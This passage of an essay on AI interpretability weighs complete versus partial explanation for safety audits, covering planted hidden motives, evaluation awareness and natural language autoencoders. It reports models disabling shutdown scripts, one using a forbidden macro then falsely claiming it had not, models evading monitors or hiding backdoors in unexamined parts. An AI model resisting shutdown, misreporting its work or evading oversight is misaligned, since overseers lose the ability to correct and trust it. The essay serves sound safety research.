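This reply is stronger for some questions than for others. Finding one working mechanism shows that a model can recognise French, whatever else the model contains, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every possible mechanism. Questions about how a model does something fall in between. A researcher who has traced a mechanism that leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" has learned something true, but can't say what the model would do without it until someone has looked for backup mechanisms.

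AI systems could do the reading instead. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions of neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues plan to automate the tracing of their graphs. This would avoid the limits of human memory, but it would fail the commenter's first standard, which rules out delegation. People would also have to trust or check the answers. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and compact proofs are designed to be easy to check, but they have so far worked only for tiny networks.

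An agreed definition would also be more necessary if the readers were AIs, because a system that searches for short, high-scoring explanations will exploit any weakness in the score. Drori's much simpler search exploited such a weakness when it found an accurate circuit for a nonsense task.

The remaining option is to accept approximate arguments that hidden structure is unlikely to matter. The commenter was once more optimistic about these arguments, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make them hard to make in practice. They typically assume that unexamined parts roughly cancel out or do little. That assumption fails if some of those parts take over when others are missing, or consistently counteract the parts researchers understand.

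The commenter also asks why anyone would still call such work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The difference is that researchers doing a pragmatic study can stop once they have answered their question, while those giving an approximate account of a whole network have to estimate how much the unexamined parts contribute. ARC tries to do this with its estimates of accuracy, but they don't yet work for a network with 432 parameters.

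The commenter supports most of the research Gao describes, and mainly dislikes presenting something that is probably impossible as the goal. Gao acknowledges that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, but argues that it is worth trying because success would be very valuable.

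## Whether safety work needs a complete explanation

Sharkey wanted comprehensive interpretability for safety reasons, and in 2023 he argued that most of the benefit would come only near full coverage. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to explain whole models.

### The threshold argument

Sharkey argued that an auditor who may have overlooked a dangerous circuit can't say that a model is safe. Regulators would find it hard to require such audits, because effective rules usually need technical clarity. Rival developers can't use incomplete explanations to reassure each other about their systems. Alignment researchers who use interpretability to check their own methods have the same problem, especially if a model hides dangerous thoughts in parts nobody has examined. All these uses need fairly strong confidence that nothing important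 is missing, so Sharkey expected partial progress to bring much less than a proportional gain in safety.

Sharkey was even stricter about training against interpretability tools, which means penalising a model whenever a tool detects something bad. A model can escape the penalty by evading the tool instead of improving. He would want provably complete coverage first, or some other reason to think the model couldn't evade the tool.

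The argument depends on how much confidence a partial search gives. Suppose a search has a probability *d* of finding a dangerous mechanism if there is one, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of danger after} = (1-d)\times\text{odds of danger before}$$

For a model that had a 10% chance of containing such a mechanism, the results are as follows.

| Chance of finding the mechanism (*d*) | Remaining risk after a clean result |
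|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.11% |

The risk falls steadily as *d* rises, and a threshold appears only when someone has to decide whether to accept the model. A regulator who tolerates a risk of 0.1% would reject the model after any of these four searches, because *d* would have to be at least slightly above 0.99. Raising *d* from 0.15 to 0.9 would remove most of the risk without changing the regulator's decision.

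The value of *d* can also differ from the share of the network that researchers have explained. Explaining 90% of the network makes *d* 0.9 only if the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Dictionaries tend to omit rare mechanisms, and a model under pressure to hide something would hide it in the unexplained part. If the explained 90% had only a 20% chance of containing the mechanism, a clean result would reduce the risk from 10% to 8.2%. Sharkey's suspicion is therefore reasonable when certifying a model that might be hiding something.

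The argument for a complete explanation is less convincing when the goal is to find and fix problems. A developer who finds a third of a model's faults can repair that third even if the rest remain undiscovered. The benefit is roughly proportional to the share of faults found, and could be greater if the easiest faults to find are also the most common.

Even a complete explanation wouldn't make developers trust each other unless outsiders could check it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Under the terms of this review, nobody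 could have checked an explanation of the model's weights, however good it was.

### Gao's case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which Gao presents as a personal opinion rather than the view of OpenAI's interpretability team, gives two reasons to aim for full understanding.

Behaviour can't always separate competing hypotheses about a model. A model that is scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) may pass the same tests as one that has no hidden aims. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, but together they may give a misleading picture. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program's state directly, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

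The debugger comparison supports better inspection more clearly than it supports complete explanation. Programmers using a debugger don't usually read the whole program. They pause it near the fault and inspect it there. They can do this because the fault has already produced a symptom, but a scheming model that never slips up produces no symptom to show researchers where to look. For such a model, Gao's argument does lead to the same conclusion as Sharkey's, because researchers would have to examine the whole network.

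The other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, so safety researchers need knowledge that will still apply to them. Gao compares a fix that nobody understands to changing settings in broken software until it works again. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to anticipate what would break it.

General principles learned from one model may carry over to the next, but a complete list of the first model's neurons would be out of date when the next appeared. Under Gao's plan, researchers would improve their measures until they had a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use what they learned from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. Explaining the small model completely would be valuable mainly for the recurring patterns it revealed, since nobody needs assurance that GPT-1 is safe.

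A reader who agreed with Gao added that many safety methods find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which encourages models to stop producing the signal. The reader thought full understanding would be more robust to this and would let developers correct a problem at its source. Another reader thought the danger was even greater, because an AI might encrypt its thoughts and leave overseers with nothing to read. A list of features would not reveal encrypted thoughts either, but an account of the network's computation might still reveal the step that decrypts them.

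### Google DeepMind's case for partial understanding

A few days before Gao's essay, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team was disappointed with progress and that existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, such as long chains of reasoning by models acting as agents.

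The team now picks a goal that would help with future AI, then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful systems, for example, the proxy task might be for researchers to discover an aim planted in a current model without being told what it is. The team chooses problems where its experience with models' internals gives it an advantage, and tries the simplest methods first.

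Its main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took one pair of prompts, one that suggested a test and one that suggested real use, and calculated the difference between the activations they produced. Subtracting this difference while the model ran made it act less as if it were being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better.

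Google DeepMind acknowledges that the subtracted vector in such experiments might contain something related to misalignment itself, in which case subtracting it would cause the bad behaviour rather than reveal it. The team doubts that this happened here.

This case is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but Anthropic already knew what to look for. Researchers who had never thought of evaluation awareness might have accepted the 0%. The case is therefore little evidence that partial understanding can reveal problems nobody suspects.

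The team had a similar experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It first tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls learning little from the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tested what the autoencoders were useful for. It had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. But the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, which is what comprehensive methods are supposed to do.

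Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group later repeated the test on some of OpenAI's Codex models, which still occasionally resisted shutdown, so confusion may not explain every case.

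Nanda doesn't dispute that full coverage would be valuable. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic way to provide the "robust guarantees" some people want. Podcast host Robert Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead". If such guarantees are out of reach, the useful work is whatever helps without providing them.

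Some readers thought the Google DeepMind team was giving up too easily. One commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that asking how work will be useful within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk from AI even if they never solve the whole problem. The team accepts that it has given up in "a strictly technical sense", and says its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs.

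The team also disagrees with Gao about where to start. It says that work on toy models or GPT-2 small needs an especially convincing link to safety, because the results may be quirks that don't generalise. Gao wants to begin with small models, where researchers can hold their explanations to a high standard. Each approach carries a real risk, so it makes sense for OpenAI and Google DeepMind to try different ones, as another reader suggested, as long as they publish the results.

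### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team had also been working towards a complete explanation. Until recently, it mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

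One reason is that there are more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was happening inside a model when it acted and what led to its decision. The team also wants to catch such behaviour during training and use, and to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

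Another reason is that reading models' written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens part of Google DeepMind's case for simple methods, since the Gemini shutdown study depended on written reasoning. But it only establishes a need for tools that read activations, and those could be useful long before they explain a whole network.

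These reasons would apply even if full understanding were achievable, because people investigating a recent incident can't wait for it. The reasons don't settle whether Anthropic could ever certify a model without full understanding.

### A model with a planted motive

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive and asked researchers who didn't know the motive to find it. This auditing game directly tested whether methods that don't fully explain a model can find a hidden problem.

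Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and explained how it got its motive. It was first trained on documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 biases said to be shared by all reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. These included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the language model to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why.

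An auditor might easily notice that the model puts chocolate in unlikely recipes. To win, the auditor has to find out that the model does this and other odd things because it knows they exploit errors in reward models.

Early successes relied on the training data. Google DeepMind points out that the researchers in 2025 had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". AI agents later succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the documents about the invented paper. That is discouraging for anyone looking for unsuspected problems, because a real hidden motive might come from only a few documents among billions, or from no particular documents.

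### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the game with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Instead of rewriting an activation as a sum of dictionary entries, an NLA describes it in ordinary sentences, then tries to recover the activation from the text alone:

$$h \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbalizer}}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \hat h$$

Both the verbalizer and the reconstructor begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation *h*, inserted in place of a token's usual vector, and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and outputs an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*. Training lowers the average squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*. The reconstructor learns directly from this error, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with more reward for descriptions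 that lead to better reconstructions.

The researchers report the share of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so a reconstruction that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The text *z* can score well without making sense to people. In early runs it sometimes became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore started training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the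 ordinary meaning of the text.

NLAs have led to discoveries that researchers might not have made by testing a list of known concepts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model began to write Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This pattern led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The researchers already knew about the behaviour, but nobody had proposed this cause before seeing the NLA's descriptions.

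During an audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code saying it had used none. The NLA's descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not.

The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't express. They used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the response if any description mentioned being in a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, they counted 16% of responses on a test of destructive coding, though the model never said it was being tested. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the figures, as expected if the NLA is detecting awareness.

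These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model believes it is being tested. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. Random sampling probably explains part of the shortfall. If only 10 of a response's 5,000 tokens carry readable signs of awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

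### Wrong descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean history, named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and true statements were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

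Researchers can check a description's claims about the text by reading the text, but they can't check its claims about the model's thoughts that way. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it might infer more than the activation contains. One objection in the discussion around *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is that NLAs can invent the thoughts someone is trying to monitor. The researchers partly answer this by editing descriptions and observing the effect. When they replaced the rabbit in a description with a mouse, turned the edited text back into an activation and steered the model in that direction, the model changed its planned rhyme about half the time. The description evidently captured something the model used, although the new rhymes were sometimes odd.

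NLAs can also miss information that other methods can detect in the activations. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be unable to put the trigger into words. An NLA describes what one activation contains, but not how the network computed it or how later layers use it.

The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and long transcripts are common in real audits.

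### What a clean audit would prove

In the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that excluded the documents about the invented paper. AI agents then questioned the model, examined its internals and reported what they thought was behind its behaviour. Agents that had the NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents without the NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

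This is progress on a hard version of the test. Some descriptions named the Oxford study in response to general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" But the NLA mainly helped the agents connect the odd behaviours they found to a common motive, and didn't significantly increase the number they found.

Suppose an auditor had the same 15% chance of finding a dangerous motive in a new model. By the earlier calculation, one clean audit would reduce a 10% risk to 8.6%. If audits were independent, ten would have about an 80% chance of finding the motive, and ten clean results would reduce the risk to about 2%. But repeated audits with the same tool aren't independent. When the researchers trained the NLA on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, instead of just before the middle, its output didn't mention reward models, though it did mention particular biases. An auditor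 who had chosen the later layer could have run the NLA many times without finding the motive.

The new model might also be harder to interpret than the one in the game, which had trained on documents that described its motive. A motive that developed without such documents might have no convenient name. Anthropic calls the game a "toy model of misalignment" and treats the results cautiously.

Other incomplete tools also have limits. For example, the neuron comparisons that Shone and Dunlap used require an earlier version of the model, which a developer auditing it after its original training may not have. A discovery made with any of these methods can be convincing once researchers confirm it by other means, but finding no problem is reassuring only to the extent that the method was likely to detect one.

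### Does the danger lie in the readable part?

Sharkey and Google DeepMind seem to differ partly in what they expect the unexplained part of a model to contain. The DeepMind team thinks models have some readable structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. The team wants to find out how much it can do with the readable structure while ignoring the rest or limiting the harm the rest could do.

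Partial coverage might give good protection against elaborate scheming but very little against backdoors. A model that carries out a long deception has to keep track of what it has said and what it is hiding, which should leave traces in many activations. A backdoor only has to detect its trigger, so it could fit in the unexplained part of the network and stay inactive during every audit. Nobody has measured how well partial coverage protects against naturally occurring dangers in large models, and planted ones may be easier to find.

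### Time and AI labour

Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within two to five years. On that schedule, a tool that works now is more useful than a better one that may never arrive. The team would favour regular practical tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because research without them is slower and can go off course for months. Gao replies that ambitious research can already be tested using measures on which current methods still do badly. Both sides agree that research needs feedback, but DeepMind wants it to come from useful tasks.

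The reader who defended ambitious work against the problem of hiding suggested judging an approach by whether it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps "lots of AI labour". AI labour changes the comparison because agents might do many years of human work in a short time. Cammarata also favours having agents run large-scale experiments on neurons.

Describing every part of a network seems affordable. If describing a neuron took a dollar's worth of computing, describing all 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B would cost $1.6 million, a small sum for a large AI company. Testing the connections between neurons would cost far more. Those neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, so testing every pair at a dollar each would cost over a trillion dollars, and some mechanisms involve many more than two neurons. Agents would need a good way to decide which combinations to skip,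 and would have to show that the skipped ones were harmless.

Faster AI research would also mean that the models that need explaining arrive sooner, so using agents for the work doesn't necessarily give researchers more time. Agents could help most if developers used them to study existing models before building much more capable ones. Someone would still have to check the agents' explanations, particularly if the agents might have the same faults they were looking for.
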